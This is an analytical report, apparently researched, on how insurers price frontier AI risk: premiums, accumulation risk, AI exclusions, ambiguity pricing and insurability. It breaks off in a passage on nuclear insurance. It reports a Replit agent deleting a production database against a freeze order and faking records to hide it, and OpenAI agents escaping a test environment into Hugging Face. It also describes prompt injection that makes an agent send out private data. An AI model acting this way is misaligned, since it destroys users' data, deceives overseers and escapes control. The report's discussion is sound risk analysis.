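# Do insurers need capability benchmarks and agreed risk thresholds to price frontier AI risk?

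## What insurers are being asked to price, and the claim in dispute

Frontier AI insurance covers losses arising from the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Its main buyers are developers, which train these models, and deployers, which use them in their products or business. Deployers often build AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks such as placing orders, moving money or changing software with little human supervision. A few specialist firms and large reinsurers sell policies that name AI, but most of the exposure is in ordinary business policies written without AI in mind. Insurers, brokers and researchers disagree about whether anyone can price this risk properly before there are reliable measures of what models can do and some agreement on how much risk is too much.

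### The parts of a premium

To set the premium, the price of a policy, an insurer starts with the expected loss, which is the probability of each possible claim times its cost, summed over the policy period. It then adds its expenses, a profit, and the cost of holding enough capital to pay claims in a bad year.

premium = Σ (probability of claim × cost of claim) + expenses + profit + cost of capital

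The loading is whatever an insurer adds to the expected loss. It can include a charge for uncertainty when the insurer does not trust its own estimate of that loss.

In an invented example, a retailer runs an AI customer-service agent, and its insurer estimates a 2% chance of a $500,000 claim and a 10% chance of a $20,000 claim in the coming year. The expected loss is $10,000 plus $2,000, or $12,000. The insurer adds $5,000 for expenses and $1,000 for profit. It also sets aside $50,000 of capital for the policy, on which its investors want 8% a year, adding another $4,000. The premium is therefore $22,000. If the chance of the large claim is really 5%, the expected loss alone is $27,000, and the insurer has unknowingly sold the policy for less than it expects to pay in claims.

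The capital term depends on whether claims arrive separately or together. An insurer with 1,000 such policies expects about 20 large claims a year, and if the claims are independent, it will see between about 11 and 29 in most years. If all 1,000 retailers run the same model and one defect makes every agent fail in the same week, claims total $500 million against $22 million in premiums. Insurers call this accumulation risk, the chance that one cause produces claims on many policies at once.

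Underwriters decide whether to insure an applicant, at what price and on what terms, including the limit, which is the most the policy will pay. Reinsurers insure the insurers, taking a share of losses too large for one company. Brokers negotiate with insurers on behalf of buyers, and reinsurance brokers do the same for insurers buying reinsurance. Much of the public information about AI insurance comes from brokers and from firms that sell AI policies, who know the market best but also earn more if it grows.

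### Three kinds of loss

Ordinary claims against deployers are the closest to what insurers already know. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy and the airline had to honour it, at a cost of CAD 812. A deployer can also damage itself. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, mention a coding agent from the software firm Replit that had instructions to freeze all changes, deleted a production database and then faked about 4,000 records to cover it. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance; his many co-authors include staff of insurers, brokers, universities and AI developers.)

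Claims against developers are fewer but larger. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, lists a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic, a $110 million defamation claim against Google over its AI search summaries, and a suit against OpenAI by the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. Developers shift part of their exposure to customers by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, though OpenAI and several rivals protect customers against intellectual-property claims. So a deployer whose agent injures or defames somebody can usually recover little from the company that built the model.

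In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British disputes law firm Stewarts, points out that a typical cyber policy pays the victim of unauthorised access whether the intruder was a person or an AI. The company whose agent did the damage may not be covered, because its own cyber policy does not automatically cover attacks on others, and its errors-and-omissions policy, which covers professional mistakes, generally requires a wrongful act by the company itself.

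Then there are society-wide catastrophes, by which Trout and colleagues mean the collapse of critical infrastructure, systemic economic disruption, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. They think private insurers could struggle through disasters costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, but that anything larger would be nearly impossible to insure without governments.

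The distinction matters for pricing. CSIS compares the Air Canada refund with the Anthropic settlement, notes that AI losses span six orders of magnitude, and concludes that any premium is a guess. But that range includes a refund dispute at a deployer, a copyright suit against a developer, and a $25 million fraud at the engineering firm Arup, where criminals used faked video of executives. No underwriter would put those in one class and charge them the same rate. Losses should vary much less within a narrower class, such as AI customer-service agents at retailers, although nobody yet has the claims data to show it.

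### Tests and thresholds

A capability benchmark, such as the advanced science questions in GPQA Diamond, is a fixed set of tasks used to score what models can do and compare them. A performance evaluation tests how often a particular system fails under the conditions in which its owner will use it. In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system fail to find out how bad a failure can be. A performance evaluation helps estimate the probability of a claim in the formula above, and red teaming helps estimate its cost, but a benchmark score does not directly measure either. A model that answers more science questions correctly may be safer for a retailer to use, or the retailer may take on more risk by trusting it with more.

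A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, such as being able to find and exploit unknown software flaws without help, at which a developer or a rule requires extra safeguards. A risk threshold is a stated probability and severity of harm above which an activity counts as unacceptable, such as a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills a thousand people. Unlike a capability threshold, a risk threshold is expressed in the terms insurers use, probability and severity. But it gives the level of risk that people will tolerate, and an underwriter still has to find out the actual level.

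### Gallagher Re's claim

In June 2026 Gallagher Re, a global reinsurance broker, published a report on how insurers should assess AI models. Ed Pocock, the report's author and the firm's global head of cyber security, made the claim in dispute: "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced" (quoted in Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*).

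The argument behind the line is roughly that most published assessments of AI models are benchmark scores, which show what a model can do under controlled conditions, while insurers want to know how models fail, how often, and whether the failures could affect many customers at once. Benchmarks do not measure those things. The best-known ones no longer distinguish models even on ability, so insurers cannot use the scores to tell good risks from bad when every applicant's model scores near the maximum. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026), which gives a fuller account of the report, cites scores of about 95% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on GPQA Diamond and about 98% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet on HumanEval, a programming test.

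Gallagher Re also objects that developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable. It adds that narrow tests encourage developers to make models that behave alike, which raises accumulation risk. The range of inputs a deployed system can meet is practically endless, so no fixed set of safeguards can cover it. Some of the most capable models may also remain unavailable to independent testers. The report cites Anthropic's Mythos, which the company released only to vetted partners because the model is skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Insurers would then be pricing uncertainty instead of risk, which Gallagher Re says nearly always means higher premiums, narrower cover, or both.

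This claim is weaker than the headline version and more plausible. Gallagher Re concedes that insurers can quote without independent evaluation, but complains that the quotes will be high and crude. In his summary of the report, Pocock calls robust evaluation a "critical foundation" for the market and says current benchmarking methods must change a great deal before they can provide it. He wants something closer to performance evaluation and red teaming, repeated as developers update their models.

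Trade press accounts of the argument hardly mention thresholds. But Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2025, in testimony that CSIS quotes, that underwriting standards often set "the threshold for what is considered an acceptable risk". On that view, insurers do not need to wait for an agreed level of acceptable risk, because they set one themselves each time an underwriter turns an applicant down.

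### Three meanings of "need"

Whether insurers "need" evaluations depends on what they are trying to do, and people who disagree often have different tasks in mind.

The least demanding task is to quote any price at all. An insurer needs a premium high enough that it is willing to bear the risk, and a coverage limit low enough that a mistake will not ruin it. It can set both by judgement. Some insurers already sell AI cover, so the claim that insurers need benchmarks is false for this task.

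Quoting a price that separates good risks from bad is harder. Suppose half of the retailers in the earlier example run careful systems with an expected loss of $4,000 a year, and the other half run careless ones with an expected loss of $20,000. An insurer that cannot tell them apart must base everyone's price on the average, $12,000. The careful firms drop out because they are overpaying, the average expected loss among those who stay rises towards $20,000, and the insurer has to raise its price. Economists call this adverse selection. Gallagher Re's claim is strongest here, because a test that sorted the two groups would let the careful firms buy cover at a price worth paying. Pocock expects that without such a test, insurers will fall back on "scale and brand as proxies for safety", which would steer business towards the few biggest developers and make accumulation risk worse.

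Underwriters often lack information about deployers that is much more basic than a model evaluation. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters in the London market, surveyed 144 market participants in mid-2025. According to CSIS, the survey found that insurers often cannot tell whether a customer uses AI in its ordinary business, and that underwriters collect little data on this. A questionnaire would fix some of that. The insurer Beazley now requires applicants to answer structured questions about how they govern AI as a condition of cover. The answers cost little to collect and describe the deployer's own system and controls, which no test of the underlying model can do, but their weakness is that they are self-reported.

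The hardest task is to offer limits large enough for developers, who face claims in the billions. The capital term in the formula is as much an obstacle as the expected loss. Suppose a flawless test showed a 1% chance per year of a $10 billion claim. The expected annual loss would be $100 million, which a large developer could pay, but somebody would still need to have $10 billion available to cover the claim. Better evaluation might persuade investors to put up more capital, since they would better understand the risk they were backing, but it would not reduce the possible loss unless somebody acted on the results.

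A checklist that the industry has used since 1982 supports the same conclusion. The Swiss Re actuary Baruch Berliner proposed nine criteria for whether private insurers can cover a risk. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, applied them to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and found that it failed three outright. According to CSIS, two of these are maximum possible loss and information asymmetry, meaning that the customer knows far more about its own AI than the insurer does. The CSIS paper is inconsistent about the third, giving loss frequency in one place and average loss in another. Evaluation could reduce the asymmetry. The maximum possible loss depends mostly on how many businesses use the same few models, and according to Trout and colleagues, over 80% of deployments rely on just three providers.

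### Silent cover and the exclusions of 2026

Most insurers now carry AI risk without pricing it. Lawyers and insurers call cover "silent" when an older policy neither mentions nor excludes AI, so that AI losses may be covered by default. Under affirmative cover, the policy names AI losses and the insurer prices them. Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is silent, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a story by Jean Eaglesham of the Wall Street Journal. Trout and colleagues give the same share for AI agents as of March 2026, but three of the co-authors work at Aon, so both figures probably come from the same estimate.

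Silent cover is unreliable for policyholders. The National Law Review examines the usual business policies and finds that coverage is open to dispute under most of them. A general liability policy pays for injury or damage from an "occurrence", meaning an accident, and an insurer may dispute whether an AI system's output was one. A professional liability insurer may say that relying on a machine's answer is not a professional service. Silent cover is also bad for the insurers that sold it. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not "model, underwrite, or price AI risks" at present, so the AI part of the expected loss in the formula above is set to zero.

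Insurers have begun to prepare a way out. Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard policy forms for much of the American market, issued three optional exclusions for generative AI, and the general liability exclusion took effect on 1 January 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's description of them:

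| Form | What it removes from general liability cover |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the part that covers products and completed work |

Some insurers drafted broader wording. W.R. Berkley's proposed clause bars any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation alone might be enough to void the cover. The news site The Information reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such filings. CSIS repeats that figure and adds that more than 60 insurers filed during the year. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by the middle of 2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions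 for general liability policies across 49 states.

These numbers measure permission to exclude, and few insurers seem to have used it so far. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout as limited. AIG has no current plans to apply its exclusion, and a spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the company adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically, as is common in the industry. Stewarts wrote in December 2026 that cyber insurance policies with AI exclusions that would leave a victim like Hugging Face without cover are not yet widespread. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer whom Jergler interviewed, thinks the rise in filings probably means insurers will start using the exclusions. She may well be right, but the policies that come up for renewal in 2027 will be better evidence than the filings.

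Marsh, the largest insurance broker, opposes broad AI exclusions. Its head of insurance broking, Nick Studer, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and that Marsh would advise clients to buy elsewhere if an insurer insisted. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports his reasoning that in many losses AI is one of several causes, and nobody will be able to separate it from the others. Studer allowed that some AI risks may be wholly new to insurers, but he was not certain that any are. Marsh has an interest in opposing exclusions because it acts for the buyers of insurance, who would lose cover. Its chief executive, John Doyle, said there had been "very limited claim activity to date". This means that silent cover has cost insurers little so far, but also that they have almost no loss record from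 which to work out a price, which is why people turn to test results.

### What developers cannot buy

Insurers sell affirmative AI cover in small amounts. The reinsurer Munich Re sells a policy against errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million, and has insured the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. The specialist insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026. CSIS puts the top of this market at $25 million to $50 million per customer. That is ample for a retailer with an AI customer-service agent.

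AI developers can get very little cover relative to their potential losses. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, with Aon as broker. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover and can afford to, but that cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Lewin-Smith sells such policies, but Anthropic's own filing for a stock-market listing supports his claim. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October 2026 and quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, warns investors that after a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity or expertise to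 match the exposure. Anthropic adds that it may be unable to buy cover for certain AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, notes from the same filing that insurance for the company's directors and officers is getting more expensive, and that its policies did not pay the whole of the $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

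A company has good reason to list its risks generously in a prospectus, since investors can sue over any it left out. Still, the phrase "capacity or expertise" usefully separates two problems. Evaluations might supply the expertise. Capacity means capital, and Kalinich has explained that insurers withhold it because they could bear a large loss at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly looked at setting up captives, which are insurance subsidiaries that a company funds to cover its own losses. CSIS points out that a captive rearranges the developer's own balance sheet without adding capacity to the wider insurance market.

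## What it costs to insure a risk whose probability is unknown

An insurer can set a price without knowing the probability of a claim if it has a best estimate and some idea of how wrong that estimate might be. Uncertainty raises the insurer's costs because it has to hold more capital in case the true probability is at the high end of the range. How much a test could reduce that cost depends on whether the insurer is unsure about the overall risk across its customers or can't tell which customers are riskier.

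### One unknown probability shared by every policy

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 one-year policies, each paying $10 million if a specified AI failure occurs. If it knows that each policy has a 1% chance of a claim, and claims are independent, it expects 10 claims. The variance is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 9.9, so the standard deviation, roughly the typical gap between the actual and expected number of claims, is about 3.1.

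Now suppose that every policy has the same unknown probability of a claim, equally likely to be 0.2% or 1.8%. The insurer should expect 2 claims in the first case and 18 in the second, so the average is still 10. Chance variation around the expected number in each case contributes about 9.8 to the variance. The expected number is also 8 claims away from 10 in either case, which adds 8² = 64. The total variance is about 73.8, and the standard deviation is about 8.6 claims.

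If the insurer holds capital of 2.5 standard deviations, and its investors want 10% a year on that capital, the price works out as follows:

| | Probability known to be 1% | Probability either 0.2% or 1.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3.1 | 8.6 |
| Capital held | $79 million | $215 million |
| Expected loss per policy | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Annual cost of capital per policy | $7,900 | $21,500 |
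| Premium before expenses and profit | $107,900 | $121,500 |

So uncertainty about the probability adds about 13% to the price, which is a nuisance for the buyer but hardly enough to prevent a market. The greater danger is an insurer that treats its best estimate as certain. With only $79 million of capital, it could pay 17 claims, and if the true probability were 1.8%, it would run out of money about half the time.

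Selling more policies, which usually makes an insurer safer, barely reduces this part of the loading. Going from 1,000 policies to 100,000 cuts the capital charge per policy from $7,900 to about $790 if the probability is known, but only from $21,500 to about $20,000 if it is unknown, because any error in the estimated probability affects every policy.

Waiting a year helps much more, because by then the insurer will have seen either about 2 claims or about 18, and the chance of confusing the two is below 1%. A large insurer with a stable risk can therefore measure it from the first year of claims at no extra cost. Insurers have priced several earlier hazards on thin data while they waited for better data. Trout and colleagues doubt that this will work for AI agents, because they expect claims data to describe systems that customers have already replaced. The length of task that agents can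 complete alone doubles about every four months. Trout and colleagues want insurers to use performance evaluations in place of the missing claims record.

In this example, a test that revealed the true probability before the insurer sold any policies would save about $14,500 per policy. The premium before expenses and profit would be about $23,500 if the probability were 0.2% and about $190,500 if it were 1.8%. These average $107,000, compared with $121,500 without the test. Across 1,000 policies the saving is $14.5 million a year. All of it comes from holding less capital, because the expected loss averaged over both cases is still $100,000.

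A noisy test saves much less than its accuracy suggests. If it is right 80% of the time, the average capital charge drops from $21,500 to about $17,800. That saving of about $3,700 is a quarter of what a perfect test would save. A test that is right 90% of the time would save about half as much as a perfect one. The insurer still needs capital in case the test is wrong, because an error would affect all 1,000 policies at once.

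### Customers the insurer cannot tell apart

Suppose instead that the insurer knows half of its 1,000 customers have an annual claim probability of 0.2% and half have 1.8%, but not which customers are which. If they all buy insurance, it expects 10 claims with a standard deviation of 3.1, about the same as if every customer had a probability of 1%, so it needs no extra capital.

The pooled price is $100,000 per customer, before the capital charge and other loadings. A safe customer has an expected loss of $20,000 and might pay more than that, perhaps $50,000, for protection against a $10 million loss, but it will not pay $100,000. The safe half therefore leaves, as the careful retailers did in the earlier example, and the remaining customers have an expected loss of $180,000 each. This is adverse selection, and the insurer cannot fix it by holding more capital.

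A perfect test would let the insurer charge safe customers $20,000. Each of the 500 would be $30,000 better off than without cover, so the test would be worth up to $15 million a year to them in total. Risky customers would gain nothing, since they pay $180,000 with or without the test.

A noisy test helps only if it is accurate enough to keep safe customers in the market. At 80% accuracy, one in five of the customers who pass is risky, and the average expected loss among those who pass is $52,000. Safe customers, who will pay no more than $50,000, still leave. At 90% accuracy the average falls to $36,000, so the 450 safe customers who pass buy cover and gain $14,000 each, or $6.3 million in total. Their premiums still subsidize the 50 risky customers who pass by luck, and another 50 safe customers fail the test and go without cover. The break-even accuracy is a little over 81%, but that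 figure depends on the assumed $50,000 limit.

So the value of an AI evaluation depends on which kind of uncertainty it reduces. Testing a foundation model, the general-purpose model on which many deployers build, mostly helps the insurer estimate the probability its customers share. Testing one deployer's system helps the insurer tell riskier customers from safer ones, and errors in that sorting tend to cancel out across customers in the insurer's total.

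Adverse selection also requires customers to know their own risk, and deployers may not. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which only one business in five claimed to have a mature way of governing autonomous agents. A firm that doesn't know whether it is safe has no particular reason to leave the pool, which may be keeping the present market stable. Testing could therefore cause adverse selection if customers saw the results and insurers did not. Firms with good results would ask for a discount or leave, and the others would renew without disclosing theirs.

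Deductibles and copayments, which leave part of each loss with the customer, can partly substitute for a test. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists them among the tools against moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once insured. They also help insurers tell safe customers from risky ones. In the example, a $1 million deductible costs a safe customer $2,000 a year on average and a risky one $18,000, so a customer that readily accepts it for a modest discount is more likely to be safe.

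### What professional insurers charge for not knowing

Insurers do not always set prices according to the arithmetic above. Economists call a probability ambiguous when data are too scarce to estimate it or experts disagree about it. In a series of surveys, researchers have asked insurance professionals to price the same risk with and without ambiguity.

Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992), in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, mailed questionnaires to the 1,165 North American members of the Casualty Actuarial Society and received 469 usable replies. The actuaries had to advise an imaginary computer maker on the price of a one-year warranty for a part that cost $100 to repair. In some versions, experts had tested the part and agreed on the chance of a breakdown. In others, the experts disagreed, and the actuary was given the same number as a best estimate but told not to be at all confident in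 it. Breakdowns were either independent or perfectly correlated, meaning that if one computer failed, they all would.

The researchers divided the expected loss by the quoted price, so a lower ratio means a more expensive warranty. When the probability of a breakdown was ambiguous, the average ratio for independent breakdowns fell from 0.85 to 0.56, roughly the difference between charging $1.18 and $1.79 for each dollar of expected loss. For correlated breakdowns it fell from 0.60 to 0.36, or from about $1.67 to $2.78. Markups were also proportionally larger for rarer events. Six actuaries refused to insure at all, and five of them had been given the version with correlated breakdowns and an ambiguous probability.

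The actuaries charged much more for ambiguity even when the losses were perfectly correlated, which is odd because the capital formula does not justify a higher price in that case. If either every computer fails or none does, the whole contract is a single bet. A best estimate of 1% means a 1% chance of paying for every computer, whether or not the experts agree, so ambiguity does not change the spread of outcomes. Yet when 100,000 computers shared a 1% breakdown risk, ambiguity raised the median price per computer from about $1.22 to about $11. Between 14 and 22 actuaries answered each version, so the exact figures are shaky, but the direction was the same throughout.

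Some of them wrote their working on the form. One priced a 35% chance of a $100,000 loss at exactly $35,000 when the probability was firm, and at $43,750 when it was ambiguous, multiplying by 1.25 and labelling this "Conf factor", presumably for confidence. Others added a 20% hedge or divided by 0.7. The actuarial literature that Hogarth and Kunreuther reviewed offers two tidier rules:

premium = expected loss × (1 + a)

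premium = expected loss + λ × standard deviation

Here a and λ (lambda) are loadings that grow with the actuary's caution. The literature has little guidance on how to choose either, and of the 70 actuaries whose notes explained their reasoning, only five explicitly used the standard deviation. The loading for uncertainty depends mostly on professional judgement, so a better test lowers it only if the people setting the price trust the test.

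Actuaries advise on prices, but underwriters quote them. Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, wrote to underwriters at 190 randomly chosen insurance companies and received 171 completed questionnaires from 43 of them. One scenario was an underground tank of toxic chemicals with a 1% chance of a leak costing $1 million, so the expected loss was $10,000. The 32 underwriters who priced it gave these average premiums:

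| What the underwriter knew about the tank | Average premium |
|---|---|
| Agreed probability, known loss | $17,500 |
| Agreed probability, loss anywhere from $0 to $2 million | $24,400 |
| Disputed probability, known loss | $27,000 |
| Disputed probability and uncertain loss | $32,300 |

The underwriters quoted prices 54% higher when the probability was disputed, and 85% higher when the loss was also uncertain. For an earthquake risk with the same expected loss, a disputed probability added only about 19%. Even when nothing was in dispute, they quoted well above the expected loss, although the instructions on the form were to leave out expenses and profit. They may have been protecting their companies' other business.

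These charges can also compound. Kunreuther and colleagues point out that an underwriter may add a margin for ambiguity without realising that the actuary already has, and a reinsurer may then add its own. If all three added 25%, the price would nearly double. They suggest that each party disclose its adjustment to the next, which would cost much less than a new evaluation.

The newest of these experiments used numbers closer to what a modelling firm might supply. In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) asked 80 people at American insurers, most of them actuaries, to price cover for 1,000 homes against fire, flood or hurricane damage costing $100,000 a home. In the scenarios, two modelling firms either agreed on an annual probability of 1%, agreed only on a range from 0.5% to 2%, or disagreed, with one giving 0.5% and the other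 2%. Averaged across the hazards, one-year premiums were 25% higher when the firms agreed only on a range, and 30% higher when they disagreed, than when they agreed on 1%.

Much of that increase may not come from aversion to ambiguity. The midpoint between 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer that used the midpoint would already charge 25% more than at 1%. Cabantous and colleagues tried to correct for this by subtracting the expected loss from each premium, but they subtracted $1,125 where the midpoint gives $1,250. With the right figure, the average margin above expected loss is about $860 when insurers were given a range and $820 when the estimates disagreed, compared with $630 when the probability was agreed. Ambiguity therefore still seems to raise premiums, but by less than the full increase suggests. *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance* (2007), an earlier survey of 78 French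 actuaries, also found significantly higher premiums when the probability was ambiguous.

When the modelling firms disagreed about house fires, for which insurers have plenty of data, only 60% of respondents judged both firms competent, down from 100% when the firms agreed. For hurricanes, disagreement made little difference, and respondents found a range of estimates more normal than a precise one. If insurers come to see AI failures as they see hurricanes, evaluators could report honest ranges without losing credibility.

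None of these surveys recorded real sales. The respondents had no competitors and no money at stake, and the people who replied may differ from those who did not. Kunreuther and colleagues also surveyed reinsurers, but only 9% replied, so they interviewed some too. The preliminary findings from those interviews bear more directly on Gallagher Re's claim than the survey percentages do. Reinsurers said that if experts disagreed about the probability, or the risk was merely unfamiliar, they would probably sell the cover and might charge more. But if they felt that "there is something you don't know that could make a difference", or were unsure how good the information was, they tended to refuse at any price.

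The researchers attribute that refusal to adverse selection. A reinsurer that suspects the other side knows more has reason to worry that the business it is offered is bad, and charging a higher price makes that more likely. For AI, this suggests that insurers can still offer an expensive quote for a new model that nobody fully understands, but may offer none for a model whose developer holds unpublished test results. Pocock's line about models that "cannot be independently evaluated" therefore applies more strongly when the developer holds such results than when nobody fully understands the model.

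### Why the cheapest quote may be the worst estimate

A cautious insurer charges more when the probability of a loss is unknown, but a competitor that charges too little can win the customer. In an auction for a sealed jar of coins, for example, bidders can only guess what the jar contains, and the highest bidder usually pays too much. Palmowski (2017), in *A Note on VaR for the Winner's Curse*, traces the term "winner's curse" to a 1971 study of oil companies and notes that in insurance the lowest price wins instead. The insurer that gets the customer is therefore likely to be the one that underestimated the risk most.

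Suppose five insurers bid for a policy with a true expected loss of $100,000. Their estimates are right on average, but each has an independent error with a standard deviation of $30,000. The lowest of the five estimates will average about $65,000, so if every insurer bids its own estimate, the winner loses about $35,000 on average. Cutting the standard deviation to $10,000 reduces that loss to about $12,000, while adding more bidders increases it.

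A sensible insurer adds a margin to protect itself against the winner's curse. Mumpower (1991), in *Risk, Ambiguity, Insurance, and the Winner's Curse*, applied this idea to insurance, and Hogarth and Kunreuther cite his argument as one reason ambiguous risks cost more to insure, since each insurer needs a larger margin when the probability is more doubtful. Test results that every insurer can see would bring their estimates closer together and shrink that margin, but an error in the test would make all the insurers wrong in the same direction.

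Laboratory experiments have tested whether bidders protect themselves enough against the winner's curse. Bazerman and Samuelson, in *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize*, found that the degree of uncertainty affects both how often the curse occurs and how much winners lose. *The Common Probability Auction Puzzle* (2022) reports that subjects who had to guess an object's value bid too much, while those who had to guess a probability bid less than theory predicts and suffered less from the curse when they won. For an insurer, a cautious bid corresponds to a high premium. But the subjects were buyers, and they had no sales targets to meet.

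Commercial pressure may undo that caution. Trout notes that sceptics of insurers as private regulators have documented insurers underpricing risks to win market share. The surveys support Gallagher Re's expectation of higher premiums, but competition could also push premiums too low, and in a new market with few claims that mistake might take years to show.

### Which criteria of insurability depend on measurement

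Price is only one of Berliner's criteria for insurability. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists eight: the randomness of losses, the maximum possible loss, the average loss per event, loss exposure (how often losses occur), information asymmetry, the premium, cover limits, and compatibility with public policy. The Geneva Association lists nine, including a separate criterion for legal restrictions. Leung and colleagues condense their list to six and apply them to eight AI threats. The table below shows their scores for the two threats that contrast most clearly: hallucination, where a model presents something false as fact, and foundation-model concentration, where many businesses depend on the same few models. The last column is an assessment of what testing could add.

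| Criterion | Hallucination | Foundation-model concentration | What a test could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses occur at random | Met | Met | Very little |
| Probability and severity can be assessed | Met | Partly met | This is its main use |
| Losses are independent | Met | Not met | It can reveal a shared weakness but not remove it |
| The maximum loss is bounded | Met | Not met | Very little |
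| Both sides can accept the premium | Met | Not met | It can reduce the loading and sort customers |
| No deliberate act or moral hazard | Met | Met | Repeated checks can discourage carelessness |

Only the ability to assess a loss depends directly on measurement. Whether a premium is acceptable depends on measurement indirectly, in the two ways shown in the worked examples. When many policyholders rely on the same few foundation models, accumulation risk, the chance that many of them claim at once, is a bigger obstacle to insurance than measurement.

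The condensed list has no separate heading for information asymmetry, although it was the deciding factor in the reinsurers' refusals. Testing could help more with information asymmetry than with anything still on the list, except the ability to assess losses.

There is also reason to doubt the full marks for hallucination. Leung and colleagues describe its severity as only "at least partially assessable", and treat pricing as feasible because several insurers quote for it. They have no claims data to check whether those quotes match the risk, since no seller of AI cover in their sample has published a loss record. Their larger exercise maps 55 threats against 26 insurance products and exclusions. It relies on public material such as product pages, and counts a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing names it. On that basis 52.7% of the visible positions offer cover, which they call an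 upper limit.

A companion study that Leung and colleagues describe compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents. It found no recorded incidents of model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world comes to differ from a model's training data, yet seven products clearly cover it. Only three clearly cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift may go unreported because a model that slowly gets worse is unlikely to make the news. Drift is also easy to write into a contract, because the customer and insurer can agree on a level of accuracy and check whether the model still reaches it. Munich Re has sold cover against it since 2018. Insurers may have started with the failures they could define and measure, whether or not those were the most common.

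Underwriters can make some useful measurements without statistics. Leung and colleagues discuss the "lethal trifecta", the programmer Simon Willison's term for an AI agent that can read private data, takes in content from untrusted sources and can send messages out. An attacker can hide instructions in the untrusted content that tell the agent to send out the private data. Filters catch about 95% of known attacks, which is not enough when the attacker can keep trying. Removing any one of the three abilities blocks this kind of attack completely. An underwriter can find out whether an agent has all three by asking how the customer has set it up, and can refuse cover until the customer removes one.

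## How earlier hazards were insured before they could be measured

Insurers covered nuclear accidents, electrical fires, terrorism and computer crime before anyone had good measurements of those risks, so pricing has not historically required good measurement. The four markets fared very differently, and their results usually depended more on how much insurers could lose, and who paid for damage beyond that, than on how well anyone understood the hazard.

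### Nuclear power

In the 1950s American electricity companies largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, which insurers were not offering. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, partly to fix this. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), private insurers paid first under the Act for harm to the public, and the federal Atomic Energy Commission, which then oversaw nuclear power, guaranteed compensation beyond the private cover. The Act also capped total liability and channelled claims to the plant's operator, so its suppliers did not need separate cover. Insurers pooled their capacity in an association now called American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on this kind of policy.

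When the pool began selling cover, nobody had systematically estimated how often a reactor would have a serious accident. The first full study, WASH-1400 (the Rasmussen Report), came out in 1975, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not set safety goals until 1986. Insurers therefore sold nuclear cover for 18 years without a full estimate of accident probability, and for 29 years without an official view of how much risk was acceptable.

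Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, calls nuclear insurers' pricing "remarkably accurate" from at least the 1970s. His evidence is a 1981 study that used premiums to infer the accident rate insurers expected, which was about one serious accident per 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). WASH-1400 had put the rate at one in 20,000. Trout's longer paper on regulation by insurance reports that a 1992 Nuclear Regulatory Commission review of actual events produced an estimate closer to the insurers'.

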